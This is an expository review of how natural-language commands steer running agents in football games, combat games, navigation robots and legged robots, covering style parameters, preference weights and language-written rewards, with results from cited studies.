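# Steering AI agents with natural language while they run: turning vague instructions into behaviour

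## What it means to steer a running agent with words

Natural-language steering means changing how an autonomous program or robot behaves by speaking or typing to it in ordinary language while it is running. For example, a player in a football video game might tell the computer-controlled team to "defend a bit more for now", or a warehouse operator might tell a robot to "keep clear of people". Software has to convert these words into something definite enough to change the agent's next action, and do so in time for that action. Research comes mainly from robotics, game development and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error.

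### Agents, policies and settings

An agent is a program or robot that repeatedly observes its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) uses keepaway, a simulated football game in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents inside a square 20 metres on a side. For the player with the ball, the state is 13 numbers: distances between players, distances from the centre of the square, and angles that indicate how open each pass is. That player has three possible actions, which are to hold the ball or pass to either team-mate. The agent learns to maximise a score called the reward. In keepaway, the reward is a fixed amount for every time step in which the team still has the ball, so more reward means longer possession.

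A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks an action from the state. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a given state s. A keepaway policy might hold the ball with probability 0.9 when the nearest opponent is nine metres away, and nearly always pass when the opponent is two metres away. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected total of γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) over all time steps t, where r is the reward and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. Neither the policy nor this total takes a person's instructions as input, so once training ends, the same state produces the same probabilities whatever anyone tells the agent.

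To let a person steer the agent, designers add an input c to the policy, which carries the command. The policy becomes π(a | s, c), so the agent can act differently in the same state when c differs. In *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a five-a-side football agent at the games company Tencent, using a short list of numeric style parameters as c. Before each training match, their software draws a new c at random and adjusts the rewards to suit it, so the policy learns how to act under many values of c. A policy trained on only one value would have no reason to respond to another, so training largely determines the ways a person can later steer the agent.

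The phrase "policy parameter" has two senses here. It can mean the trained weights, the numbers inside the neural network, which papers usually write as θ. Training adjusts them over many matches, and they normally stay fixed during operation. It can also mean a setting, a number or switch that the policy receives as an input, which Sun and colleagues write as ω. Both appear in π_θ(a | s, ω). A command can change ω between one action and the next. Changing θ would take further training, and the effects could spread to situations the speaker never had in mind.

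### The control loop

Steering runs in a loop. A person speaks, and a component called the translator turns the words into settings, a goal, a program or an action. The software then changes something that the policy reads. The agent acts, and the person sees the result and speaks again if it is wrong.

An instruction to a running agent can be ambiguous if the person giving it can see how the agent has interpreted it and correct mistakes. *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (Chapman, 1990) describes Sonja, a program that plays a dungeon video game on its own and also accepts typed advice. In one episode, the adviser types "Go in and get the amulet", but the room holds two amulets. The adviser means the upper one and Sonja heads for the lower one, which the adviser can't tell until the figure on the screen has passed through the doorway and turned downwards. The adviser then types "No, the other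 one!" and Sonja changes course.

Latency, the delay between a command and the first change in behaviour, limits how well the loop can work. In the simulator that Kuhlmann and colleagues used, a player can act every 100 milliseconds, so a translator that took ten seconds to process a sentence would leave the player following its old behaviour for 100 actions. Chapman avoided this problem by having a keypress stop the game while the adviser typed.

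Steering in this sense does not require the agent to learn while it runs. Its weights can stay the same, and its earlier behaviour can return when the person withdraws the command. Talking to an agent in real time is therefore not always steering. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) separates systems that receive their instructions beforehand from systems in which a person can comment at any time step, but it describes the live comments chiefly as a way to help the agent learn.

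### What an instruction fixes

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes instructions that state an explicit goal ("go to the door on the far side of the room") from those that constrain the policy ("avoid the scorpion"). A finer division is useful for steering.

| What the instruction fixes | Example | Source of the example |
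|---|---|---|
| A target | "Get the potion" | Chapman |
| A manner | Play "tiki-taka", a style built on short passes and possession | Sun and colleagues |
| An amount | "A bit more" | The running football example |
| A priority | "Prioritize defensive duties" | Sun and colleagues |
| A duration | "Ignore the bones for now" | Chapman |
| A prohibition | "No one pass to the goalie" | Kuhlmann and colleagues |

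It is easier to tell whether an agent has complied with an instruction that sets a target than with one that says how to act. An agent told to get a potion has complied once it has the potion, and the instruction then ends. An instruction about how to act has no such test or end point. Sun and colleagues found no workable rule for deciding whether a team had carried out an abstract tactical order, so they used match statistics instead, such as shots, passes, possession and the spacing between players. These statistics are evidence that the team's style changed, but they cannot establish whether the change was the one the speaker wanted.

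Prohibitions are less simple than they look, because the agent must still find the thing to avoid. Sonja runs the same visual search for "Don't pick up the amulet" as for "Pick up the amulet". The only difference is whether the instruction counts for or against picking it up.

Many real instructions mix these kinds, and some are not phrased as orders. Chapman recorded people coaching one another at video games and found remarks such as "There's two guys in front of you". Grammatically this is a report, but the player who hears it is supposed to look and then respond.

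### Vague, ambiguous and underspecified

An instruction can fail to determine an action in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

An ambiguous expression has two or more readings. "Take the bank" could refer to a riverbank or to a bank that holds money. The classic computer examples come from Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s, which obeyed typed English orders about toy blocks on a simulated table. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) reprints a dialogue in which the user asks how many things are "on top of" green cubes, and the program asks whether that means directly on the surface or anywhere above. In another example, "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a pyramid that already stands on a block, but that reading does not fit the current arrangement of the scene, so the program discards it and carries out the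 other one.

An underspecified instruction leaves out something the agent needs to act. When the user tells Winograd's program to "grasp the pyramid" and there are three pyramids in view, the program can parse the words but lacks the information to pick a pyramid. An instruction can also leave out when to act. In Chapman's recordings, one player tells another to turn left while there is a wall on the left. The listener turns at the next junction, or later if an enemy is shooting there. Chapman interprets "Turn left" as "turn left when it makes sense to", and says no dictionary could supply that condition in advance because it depends on everything else in the situation.

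A vague expression, such as "a bit", "aggressive" or "close", has no sharp boundary or fixed amount. If a team's defensive line drops back three or four metres, that may well count as a bit. Thirty metres does not, but nobody can name the exact distance at which it stops being a bit. The menu that works for "on top of" helps less here, because the speaker may have no particular number in mind. The software has to pick a value from a range, and the speaker may then correct it.

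### "Defend a bit more for now"

All three problems turn up in six words.

"Defend" covers several activities that can conflict. A team can defend by withdrawing towards its own goal, closing the gaps between its players, chasing the opponent on the ball, or keeping the ball so that the opponents can't shoot. Sun and colleagues chose ten behaviours for their agent to adjust, and none of them is called defending. The closest are avoiding conceded goals, winning possession, spacing and formation. Two of the tactics they tested, "park the bus" and "counter attack", are both defensive in a coach's sense, but the first packs the players close together, while the second sets the team deep and leaves a larger space between defenders and forwards. A player who says only "defend" has not chosen between them. Even after that choice, there is no fixed point at which a team starts to count as defending.

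"A bit" gives a size without a unit. It could mean a few metres, one extra player behind the ball, or a somewhat larger share of time spent marking. Whether it stands for any stable amount is disputed.

An order containing "more" is a comparison, but the speaker hasn't said what to compare with. The baseline is most likely the team's current behaviour, though it could be the behaviour before the previous order. Either way, the software needs a record of its current settings. If it translates the sentence alone, a second "a bit more" will produce the same numbers as the first and nothing will change, although the speaker clearly wants a further step.

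"For now" implies that an instruction will end but doesn't specify when. The player might mean until the pressure eases, until half-time, or until further notice. Chapman observed that people rarely indicate when a suggestion stops applying, and Sonja had to decide when to drop one.

The sentence also leaves out who should defend and how many scoring chances the team may give up for the extra safety, since players who stay back are not attacking.

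### How the problem arose

Early work moved from programs that handled language well in a static world to programs that handled a changing world with very little language. SHRDLU, described in Winograd (1971), *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, and best remembered from Winograd's 1972 book, combined grammar, a memory of the conversation and a model of the table-top. It asked the user for clarification only when these failed to settle what a sentence meant. It took 10 or 15 seconds on average to respond. Nothing on the table moved unless the program moved it, so the delay did no harm and there was no ongoing activity to redirect.

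Sonja, a game-playing agent from 1990, could receive an instruction while fighting a monster and would keep fighting if that made sense. It recognised only a few dozen instructions. Each one set a flag that stayed on until the program cleared it, and the flags could only influence the choice between actions that were already sensible. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, let an observer give a learning agent advice at any time, but the observer had to write it in a simple programming language. Kuhlmann and colleagues then tried to return to English. Their translator, which turned coaching sentences into a formal language for simulated football, got about a third of new sentences completely right. In separate keepaway trials, a rule that matched the situation added 2.0 to the agent's estimate of an action's value, or subtracted 2.0 if the rule prohibited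 the action. Advice to hold the ball when no opponent was within eight metres produced consistently longer possession. However, each rule stayed in force for the whole experiment, so nobody steered the agent while it ran.

Deep neural networks changed the scale of the games more than the nature of the instructions. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) trained an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that their standard learning agent scored zero. They gave the agent a fixed list of English steps ("Climb down the ladder", "Get the key"), fed the current step into the policy and added a small reward for completing it. The agent reached 3,500 points, against 2,500 for the best entry on a public leaderboard. In *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States*, Waytowich,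 Barton and colleagues (2019) matched five commands, such as "Build a supply depot", to situations in a strategy game, aiming to use the matches for a similar extra reward. Both projects used language to make training easier, and their commands name steps that software can check off. Vague words like "a bit" had hardly appeared in such research, and Luketina and colleagues noted in their 2019 survey of the field that most studies relied on sentences generated from templates rather than on anything people had said.

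### Five views and four questions

Researchers and developers now take five main views of how to get from the words to the behaviour:

1. Translate the words into a few named settings that a trained policy already reads.
2. Translate the words into a goal, and let the agent work out how best to achieve it.
3. Train the policy to take the words directly, as an input alongside what it observes.
4. Let a large language model, a model trained on text that can interpret instructions and call tools, choose the actions itself.
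5. Treat any first interpretation as provisional, and settle the meaning through questions and corrections.

Working systems often combine these approaches, but their supporters disagree on four questions. The first is whether a vague word such as "a bit" stands for an amount that stays the same across speakers and matches. The second is whether a command can keep its meaning while the situation changes, as when a team told to defend "for now" goes a goal behind. The third is whether an agent trained to win should follow an order to defend when it has good grounds to expect that defending will lose the match. The fourth is whether words give people more control than buttons or a slider marked "defence", which has not yet been shown.

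## First view: translate the words into a few named settings

This approach keeps language out of the agent's moment-to-moment decisions. A policy is trained to read a short list of named numbers alongside its observations, and a translator only turns a sentence into values for those numbers. Sun and colleagues call these numbers style parameters, roboticists tend to call them preference weights, and Adaptive Command, an assistant for the strategy game StarCraft II, calls them behaviour modulators.

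One advantage is that a person can read the numbers. If a football team stops attacking, a developer can see in the list that the setting for scoring has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1. The developer could not learn this from the weights inside a neural network.

Developers can also try out every setting before release. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent at Sony to fight in the action game *Horizon Forbidden West*. The agent takes 18 weights as input, each encouraging one way of fighting, such as using a spear or laying traps. The researchers ran 57,000 test battles and recorded how each setting affected the fighting and the agent's chances of winning. Changes also take effect quickly, because the agent receives the new weights at its next action. When the researchers switched from one weapon setting to another mid-fight,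 the agent took an average of 3.5 actions, or about 0.7 seconds, to follow the new setting.

The remaining argument is that this approach makes training easier. There is no good rule for scoring whether a team is playing "tiki-taka", but it is easy to reward completed passes or players who stay close together. Supporters train the policy on countable things like these and leave the translator to decide how much of each tiki-taka requires. The phrase still has to be interpreted, but developers can correct the translator without retraining the players.

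### How one policy learns many styles

Tencent's football system is called Language-Controlled Diverse Style Policies (LCDSP). It plays 3,000-step matches in Google Research Football, an open-source simulator. The policy controls a team's four outfield players and picks each player's next move from 19 actions, such as a short pass, a shot or a sprint.

Sun and colleagues first chose ten behaviours to make adjustable. Eight have a continuous setting between 0 and 1: winning, scoring, not conceding goals (labelled "Lose Goal"), holding the ball, gaining possession, passing, spacing and formation. The other two, the type of shot and the type of movement, use on/off switches.

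The researchers then wrote a reward for each behaviour and let its setting modify that reward. In the simplest scheme, which Capobianco and colleagues use for their fighting agent, the total reward is

r = r_task + θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + … + θₙrₙ

Here r_task rewards winning the fight and never changes, each rᵢ rewards one style, and θᵢ is the setting for that style. Some of the football settings work similarly, such as Lose Goal, which sets the size of the penalty for conceding. Spacing and formation act more like targets. A low spacing value rewards players for bunching together, and a high one rewards them for spreading out. Every player on the team receives every reward, whoever made the pass or scored the goal.

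The settings change at random between training matches, so the same pass may earn a large reward in one match and a small one in another. A policy that ignored the settings would therefore often do badly.

Ten settings allow far too many combinations to practise them all, and many combinations produce muddled play. Sun and colleagues draw some values more often than others, using the policy's entropy as their guide. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action in a given state, and about 2.9 (the natural logarithm of 19) if it picks all 19 actions equally often. The chance of drawing a particular value ωᵢ for a setting is proportional to

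exp(H_max − H(ωᵢ))

where H(ωᵢ) is the policy's average entropy when the setting has that value, and H_max is the highest such average for any value of the same setting. Suppose that average entropy peaks at 2.0 when the scoring setting is 0.1, and is 1.0 when the setting is 0.9. The software will then draw 0.9 about 2.7 times as often as 0.1, since e¹ is about 2.7 and e⁰ is 1. The reasoning is that low entropy indicates a definite way of playing, so practice at that value is likely to be productive.

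The rule raised the policy's total reward, averaged over random settings, to 3.50, compared with 1.81 when the software drew all values equally often. However, it also tended to favour high values for scoring and for avoiding conceded goals, which help to win matches. If a user asks for a team that barely tries to score, the policy has had less practice at that style.

Capobianco and colleagues had a similar problem with their 18 weights. When they drew all the weights independently, the agent got worse at each style, partly because many styles conflict. So they switched on one weight and left the rest at zero in about nine out of ten training fights. The agent could still combine two compatible requests, such as a weapon and a type of ammunition. In 16 such pairings, the requested weapon did the most damage of any weapon 15 times, and the requested ammunition did the most of any ammunition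 12 times. When two requests conflicted, the agent followed whichever one earned more reward, which may not be the one the user cared about.

### From a sentence to ten numbers

The football translator uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. The model converts the instruction into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small trained network turns that list into a first score Yᵢ for each setting. The same language model also processes a fixed description of each behaviour, such as what "spacing" controls. From each description, another small network produces a scale γᵢ and a shift βᵢ. The final setting is

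ωᵢ = γᵢYᵢ + βᵢ

For example, a first score of 0.8, a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 0.3 give a setting of 0.7. The descriptions never change, and training doesn't alter the language model's weights, so after training γᵢ and βᵢ are the same for every instruction. They therefore act as a fixed calibration of each setting, although Sun and colleagues present this step as a way to adjust each translation dynamically to the behaviour in question. The calibration does seem to help, since the translator's error rose from 0.671 to 0.752 without it.

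A translation takes 0.094 seconds on average. In a simulator where players act every 100 milliseconds, the new settings would arrive about one action after the order. A version with a language model six times as large had a slightly lower error, 0.629, but took 0.785 seconds.

### What the football tests found

Sun and colleagues tested the whole system with 30 instructions for each of six tactics, playing ten matches per instruction against opponents with random settings. The tactics were two attacking styles (a measured "positive attack" and an "all-out attack"), two defensive styles (park the bus and counter attack), tiki-taka, and a balanced style. The match statistics changed as a coach would expect. All-out attack brought more goals and shots than balanced play, but it won less often than positive attack because the team conceded more. Park the bus led to many draws, and tiki-taka had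 the most possession and passes.

The researchers also replaced Tencent's translator with three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. The play was broadly similar, which suggests that the trained policy accounts for much of the result and that developers can swap translators fairly freely. Tencent's translator matched the intended styles more closely than the others, but teams using it won fewer matches than teams using most of the other models. This would make sense if following a tactic sometimes means giving up chances to win.

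The same trade-off is sharper in Sony's agents. As Capobianco and colleagues raised the weight for fighting with the spear, the agent's win rate fell from nearly 1.0 to 0.4. They also applied the method to the racing game *Gran Turismo*, where settings that save fuel or tyres let the car go up to 60% longer before a pit stop but add two to three seconds to each lap. A designer can plot these trade-offs in advance and decide how far to let users adjust the settings.

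For "a bit more" to work, a small change in a setting should produce a small change in play. Sun and colleagues tested this for four of the continuous settings, moving each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and playing 1,000 matches at each value. The statistic corresponding to each setting changed smoothly and almost linearly. They also tested the two extremes of every continuous setting while holding the others at 0.5, again over 1,000 matches each.

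| Setting | Match statistic | Setting at 0 | Setting at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Share of matches won | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Goal | Goals scored | 1.39 | 3.55 |
| Lose Goal | Goals conceded | 10.91 | 1.02 |
| Formation | Goals conceded | 1.14 | 8.51 |
| Pass | Passes | 131 | 150 |
| Spacing | Passes | 163 | 118 |
| Get Possession | Times the team won the ball | 20.6 | 20.0 |

The settings' names are a poor guide to their effects. The Win setting hardly affects winning. With Get Possession at 1, the team won the ball slightly less often than with it at 0, although it held the ball for more of the match. The most reliable way to get more passes is to bring the players closer together and leave the Pass setting unchanged. A person or language model that chose settings by name alone would choose some of the wrong ones.

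### Who supplied the correct settings

Sun and colleagues tested the translator separately, training on four-fifths of 8,600 instructions and testing on the rest. They measured mean absolute error, the average gap between the translator's numbers and the correct ones. Their translator had an error of 0.671, while three rival designs adapted from earlier language-following agents had errors between 0.751 and 0.992.

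Sun and colleagues do not state the scale of this error. The figure of 0.671 is probably not the average gap per setting, because every setting lies between 0 and 1, and a translator that always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. If 0.671 is a total over ten settings, the average gap is about 0.07, which would be good. Without the scale, we can use the figures to rank the four designs, but not to tell how accurate any of them is.

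The correct settings came from language models. GPT-4 wrote the instructions from examples of the six tactics, and the researchers checked its sentences by hand. DeepSeek-R1 judged how strongly each instruction called for each behaviour, and software converted its judgements into settings. GPT-4 reviewed the results and triggered a new attempt when they looked unreasonable. Human experts then reviewed a random tenth of the pairs and every pair that had needed a new attempt. Sun and colleagues call the pass rate exceptional but give no figure.

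The error therefore measures how closely the translator copies DeepSeek-R1. A translator with a perfect score would reproduce that model's interpretation of "park the bus", even if a player meant something different. The expert review reduces this problem, but it is a weak check on exact values, because an expert who accepts 0.2 as a reasonable value for scoring might have accepted 0.35 just as readily.

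The instructions also all come from only six tactics, so a translator could probably score well by recognising the tactic and returning its typical settings. But an order such as "defend a bit more" means a small change from whatever the team is doing now, and the test doesn't measure how well the translator would handle that.

### "Defend a bit more" as a change of numbers

Suppose all eight continuous settings are at 0.5 when a player says "defend a bit more for now". A plausible translation changes two of them. The sizes of these changes are illustrative.

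| | Win | Goal | Lose Goal | Hold Ball | Get Possession | Pass | Spacing | Formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With the higher Lose Goal value, the policy plays as it learned to when conceding a goal was penalised more heavily in training. The lower Formation value keeps the players nearer their own goal.

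Both count as defending, but they affect a team's results very differently. In the tests at the extremes, a team with Lose Goal at 1 conceded 1.02 goals a match, scored 2.72 and won 54% of its matches. A team with Formation at 0 conceded slightly more, 1.14, but scored only 1.26 and won 28%. On these figures, a developer would do better to translate "defend" mainly into Lose Goal. But the player might not notice the change. With Lose Goal at 1, the team's formation statistic was 0.46, compared with 0.47 in most of the other tests, so the team stood roughly where it had before. A player who expected the defenders to drop back could reasonably conclude that the order had failed and repeat it.

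A fixed step such as 0.15 might stand for "a bit", but LCDSP can't handle "more" or "for now" on its own. Its translator receives only the sentence, so other software would have to keep track of the current values, which "more" requires, and restore the old ones when "for now" is over.

### Preference weights and the Bonn robot

Roboticists usually describe the same idea as a trade-off between objectives. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives a standard definition, written for language models, that applies equally well to robots. A preference is a list of weights w, one for each objective, with no negative values and a total of 1. A preference-conditioned policy π(a | s, w) reads the weights along with the state. Training aims for the largest possible value of

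w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w_M J_M

where Jᵢ is the total reward the policy can expect on objective i. The older approach is to train a separate policy for each preference, so that 50 preferences would take 50 training runs and 50 copies of the model.

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues trained such a policy for a simulated robot that searches houses for objects (*Promptable Behaviors*, 2023). They drew random weights for every training episode. For a robot that must not wake a sleeping child, they suggest weights of 0 for speed, 0.3 for exploring the house and 0.7 for safety, which includes not bumping into things. For a user in a hurry, they put all the weight on speed.

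They then compared several ways to find the weights that suit a person. In one, ChatGPT chose weights for five objectives from a written instruction. Its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.61 with those chosen by human experts, where 1 means that the proportions are the same. These scores are weak, because a program that always weighted the five objectives equally would score 0.45 against an expert who cared about only one of them, and 0.63 against an expert who split the weight evenly between two. In another method, users repeatedly picked the better of two groups of recorded routes, and 25 such choices were enough to reach a similarity of 0.935.

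The gap narrowed when people judged the robot's routes directly. They saw one route made for a given scenario and one made for a different scenario. They preferred the intended route 60% of the time when the weights came from language and 65% when they came from comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Even when the weights were close to the experts', people often couldn't match the resulting routes to the scenario.

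Hwang and colleagues assumed that a person's preferences stay the same over time. Real preferences often depend on the surroundings, as when someone wants a robot to keep its distance in a crowded shop but doesn't mind it coming close in an empty corridor. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, built a system in Bonn that deals with this by keeping a written record between the words and the weights. It works in four stages:

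1. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, turns a camera image into a short description of the scene. The description covers the type of room, the lighting, the objects and their rough distances, and whether people are present.
2. When the user states a preference, a language model adds, changes or deletes a rule in plain English. Each rule records the circumstances in which it applies, and the user can read and edit it. Reaching the destination and avoiding collisions are permanent requirements that user rules may not override.
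3. Another language model takes the scene description and the relevant rules and produces four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people and speed.
4. The trained policy reads the weights and drives the robot.

Errors are easier to trace than in LCDSP because the rules are in plain English. If the robot swerves around an empty chair, its owner can check whether the scene description included a person and whether there is a rule about chairs.

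Sethuraman and colleagues tested the parts separately. On 70 photographs of interiors, the vision-language model they chose named the type of room correctly 98.6% of the time but found only 53.6% of the objects. To test the last translation step, they set the correct weights for 27 scenes by hand, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The best language model, Mistral Large 2.1, was off by 0.10 on average, and the worst, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was off by 0.44. These errors are easier to interpret than the football ones because the scale is clear, although the designers still chose the correct answers themselves.

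In a user study, 24 people looked at pictures of rooms and described how they would want a robot to move there. Two language models turned these descriptions into rules, and the participants rated the results on a seven-point scale. For ease of interpretation, the rules from Mistral Large 2.1 scored 6.35 and those from GPT-4o scored 6.08. The explanations attached to the rules scored 5.88 and 5.29, respectively. The two models' ratings did not differ significantly for the step from rules to weights. The robot never drove with any of these weights during the study, so the participants' approval of the written rules and explanations doesn't show whether they would have liked the driving.

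The researchers tested the driving themselves, with five runs per condition in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket. Telling the robot to stay away from people raised its average distance from them from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office, from 1.42 to 2.01 in the kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 in the supermarket. The weights worked as intended, but they had side effects. In the kitchen, the robot that kept its distance also slowed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. Asking for efficiency there shortened the route from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but the robot again moved at only 0.09 metres per second. At those averages, the efficient trip would take about 33 seconds, compared with 14 seconds with no preference. The designers had defined efficiency as a short path, but a user in a hurry would have meant a quick trip.

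The other weakness is slow response. On average, the scene description takes 9.6 seconds, the rule update 5.9 and the translation into weights 3.3. The policy keeps driving with the old weights during this time, so the robot doesn't stop and can still detect obstacles. But a new order takes effect only after about nine seconds if the scene description is already up to date, and about 19 if it isn't. Without any preferences, the robot would finish the test routes in 12 to 14 seconds. Sethuraman and colleagues also warn that the weights may change unexpectedly if the vision-language model wrongly reports people as present or absent.

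### Foot contacts as settings

A setting can specify the timing of a robot's steps rather than a goal or a style. *SayTap* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) controls a four-legged robot through a grid of 0s and 1s. Each row represents a foot, each column represents a fiftieth of a second, and a 1 means the foot should be on the ground. A grid covers roughly half a second of movement and then repeats. In a trot, the rows for the front left and rear right feet match because diagonally opposite legs move together. GPT-4 turns the user's command into a grid and a target speed, and a policy trained on random grids moves the joints to follow them.

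Tang and colleagues compared the grid with a more conventional setting, a choice among five named gaits. The named gaits worked well for most basic commands, such as "trot forward slowly", but failed every time on five commands that called for something not on the list, such as walking on three legs with the rear right foot always in the air. With the grid, GPT-4 handled four of those five almost without error. It struggled only with a trot in which all four feet leave the ground at once.

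A finer-grained setting helps only if the translator can relate it to words. The researchers also had GPT-4 describe each foot's movement by the parameters of a sine wave, which could in principle express nearly all of the same gaits. That version was the least accurate of the three because GPT-4 could not work out which parameter values would produce which gait.

The robot also responded to vague remarks. When someone told it "Good news, we are going to a picnic!", it jumped up and down. But the researchers' prompt had already linked the bounding gait with emotion, so GPT-4 did not have to infer that link.

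### Requests the designers did not foresee

The main objection to this approach is that designers must anticipate every dimension a user might care about. A football player might tell the team to protect a tired team-mate, mark one particular opponent or waste time, but LCDSP has no setting for any of these. A robot's owner might want it never to approach from behind, but none of the Bonn robot's four weights represents direction. SayTap's comparison shows this limit, since a system choosing among five named gaits could not produce a three-legged walk, however well it translated the instruction.

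Existing tests provide little evidence of how often real requests would fall outside the list. GPT-4 wrote the football instructions to fit six tactics the designers had selected. In the Bonn study, Sethuraman and colleagues asked participants to express their preferences in terms of route length, distance from people and obstacles, and speed, which are the dimensions the robot already had.

Supporters can reply that settings can be combined. Tiki-taka isn't one of LCDSP's settings either, yet a mixture of possession, passing and close spacing gives a fair imitation of it. This works for requests that are mixtures of the existing behaviours, but not for marking one opponent, because none of the settings refers to an individual player.

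Designers can also add settings, but each new one needs a reward, and a badly written reward can cause problems that aren't apparent from the setting's name. Capobianco and colleagues wanted their agent to remove parts such as weapons and canisters from enemy machines, but their reward counted destroyed parts as well as detached ones. The agent learned to fire explosives that blew off several parts at once, which satisfied the reward but was cruder than the designers intended.

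Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, take aim at this step. They point out that methods with several objectives usually assume that somebody has already written a correct reward for each one. In their method, several teachers watch pairs of short clips of the agent and say which clip they prefer. For each teacher, the software trains a separate model that predicts rewards. If the model gives one clip a total of R₁ and the other R₂, it predicts that the teacher will choose the first with probability

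exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the teacher's choices. Different people can teach different things. An ordinary operator can judge whether a robot arm put an object in the right place, for instance, while an engineer judges whether its grip is stable. In tests on a simulated lunar lander, two simulated walking or running bodies and a robot arm that closes a drawer, Adikari and colleagues found that separate reward models worked better than the rival methods they tried.

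A coach could use something similar to add a setting for "calm" play by picking the calmer of two clips, without ever defining calmness. This makes a new setting easier to add, but somebody still has to notice that it is missing, collect the comparisons and retrain the policy. A player who asks for something new mid-match has to wait for the next version. LCDSP doesn't warn the player, because its translator produces a full set of numbers for every sentence, including those its settings cannot express.

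## Second view: translate the words into a goal and let the agent optimise it

If the software can give the agent a new goal, a player can ask for something that has no setting without waiting for the next version. The translator writes a reward to maximise or a penalty to minimise, and an optimiser searches for the behaviour that scores best. Supporters point out that people mostly describe results. For example, an owner tells a robot dog to stand up rather than to apply 15 newton-metres at the hip. Supporters therefore think the words should define success and the software should work out the movements, including ones no designer listed.

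Systems like Tencent's football agent use rewards too, but only in training. Here the reward can change while the agent runs, so the optimiser has to find new behaviour during the run. The usual method is model predictive control. At every step, a planner uses a model of the world to simulate sequences of actions a short way into the future. It picks the best sequence, carries out the first action and plans again from the new state. If the reward changes, the next plan follows the new reward without any retraining.

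### Language to Rewards

An early system of this kind came from Google DeepMind. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used a reward of the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · n(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ is the gap between a measured quantity and its target ψᵢ, n turns the gap into a penalty, and wᵢ is the weight of that penalty. Suppose the target height for a robot dog's body is 0.65 metres, roughly its height when the robot stands on its hind legs. On all fours, its body is 0.3 metres high, so the gap is 0.35 metres. With a squared penalty and a weight of 1, this term contributes about −0.12, and the planner searches for movements that bring it closer to zero.

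GPT-4 writes the reward in two stages. It first fills in a template that describes the motion in English, including the height and tilt of the body and which feet to lift. It then turns that description into code that sets the targets, using only functions the designers supplied. The code also sets how many seconds to pursue the plan, so "for now" would have to become a number.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks, nine for a simulated four-legged robot and eight for a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten rewards, and the planner tried each one 50 times. The system reliably handled 90% of the tasks. A baseline in which GPT-4 wrote programs that called fixed skills, such as walking or closing the hand, reached 50%. The baseline did well when a skill matched the request, as with touching an object, but could not produce movements that its skills didn't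 cover.

A person can also correct the robot as it moves. In one task, the user told it to lift its front right paw and then to "lift it even higher", which only requires a larger target for that paw. The code clears the old reward only when a new task begins, so this system has a baseline for interpreting "more", which Tencent's translator lacks. Teaching the robot to moonwalk took four instructions. In the last one, the user had to explain that moonwalking means travelling backwards while the feet swing as if walking forwards.

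GPT-4 can only combine reward terms from a preset list, so the system is less open-ended than you would expect from the argument for it. The terms are physical quantities such as foot height and turning speed, which allow far more combinations than a list of playing styles, but Yu and colleagues concede that a request like "walk gracefully" is hard to express. Their rewards also can't change over time. A football planner would have the further problem of predicting how the opponents will respond, as well as how bodies move.

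### Later systems

Recent systems differ mainly in how much of the goal the language model may write. In the most restricted ones, the model adjusts numbers in a formula that experts wrote. This is much like setting preference weights over fixed objectives, except that a planner works out the actions afresh. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) applies this approach to a simulated car at TU Delft. GPT-4o-mini scores six cost terms on a scale up to 10 and sets a target speed. When a passenger said "I'm feeling dizzy", the model scored the penalties for acceleration and rapid steering at 7 each. For "I am running late", it scored them at 3 and 4 and set a target speed of 15 metres per second. When the passenger then said "We are very late, please be quick", it lowered the scores to 2 and 3 and raised the target speed to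 20.

Most people would expect those scores, but the resulting driving was more surprising. While the car merged into traffic, its average acceleration was 0.25 metres per second squared for the dizzy passenger and 0.22 after the passenger felt better and asked it to drive normally. "Be conservative" produced 0.28, the same as "please be quick". These differences are small and come from a single traffic scene, where other cars limited what this one could do. Still, raising the penalty on acceleration did not reliably reduce acceleration, because the planner weighed that penalty against every other term in the formula.

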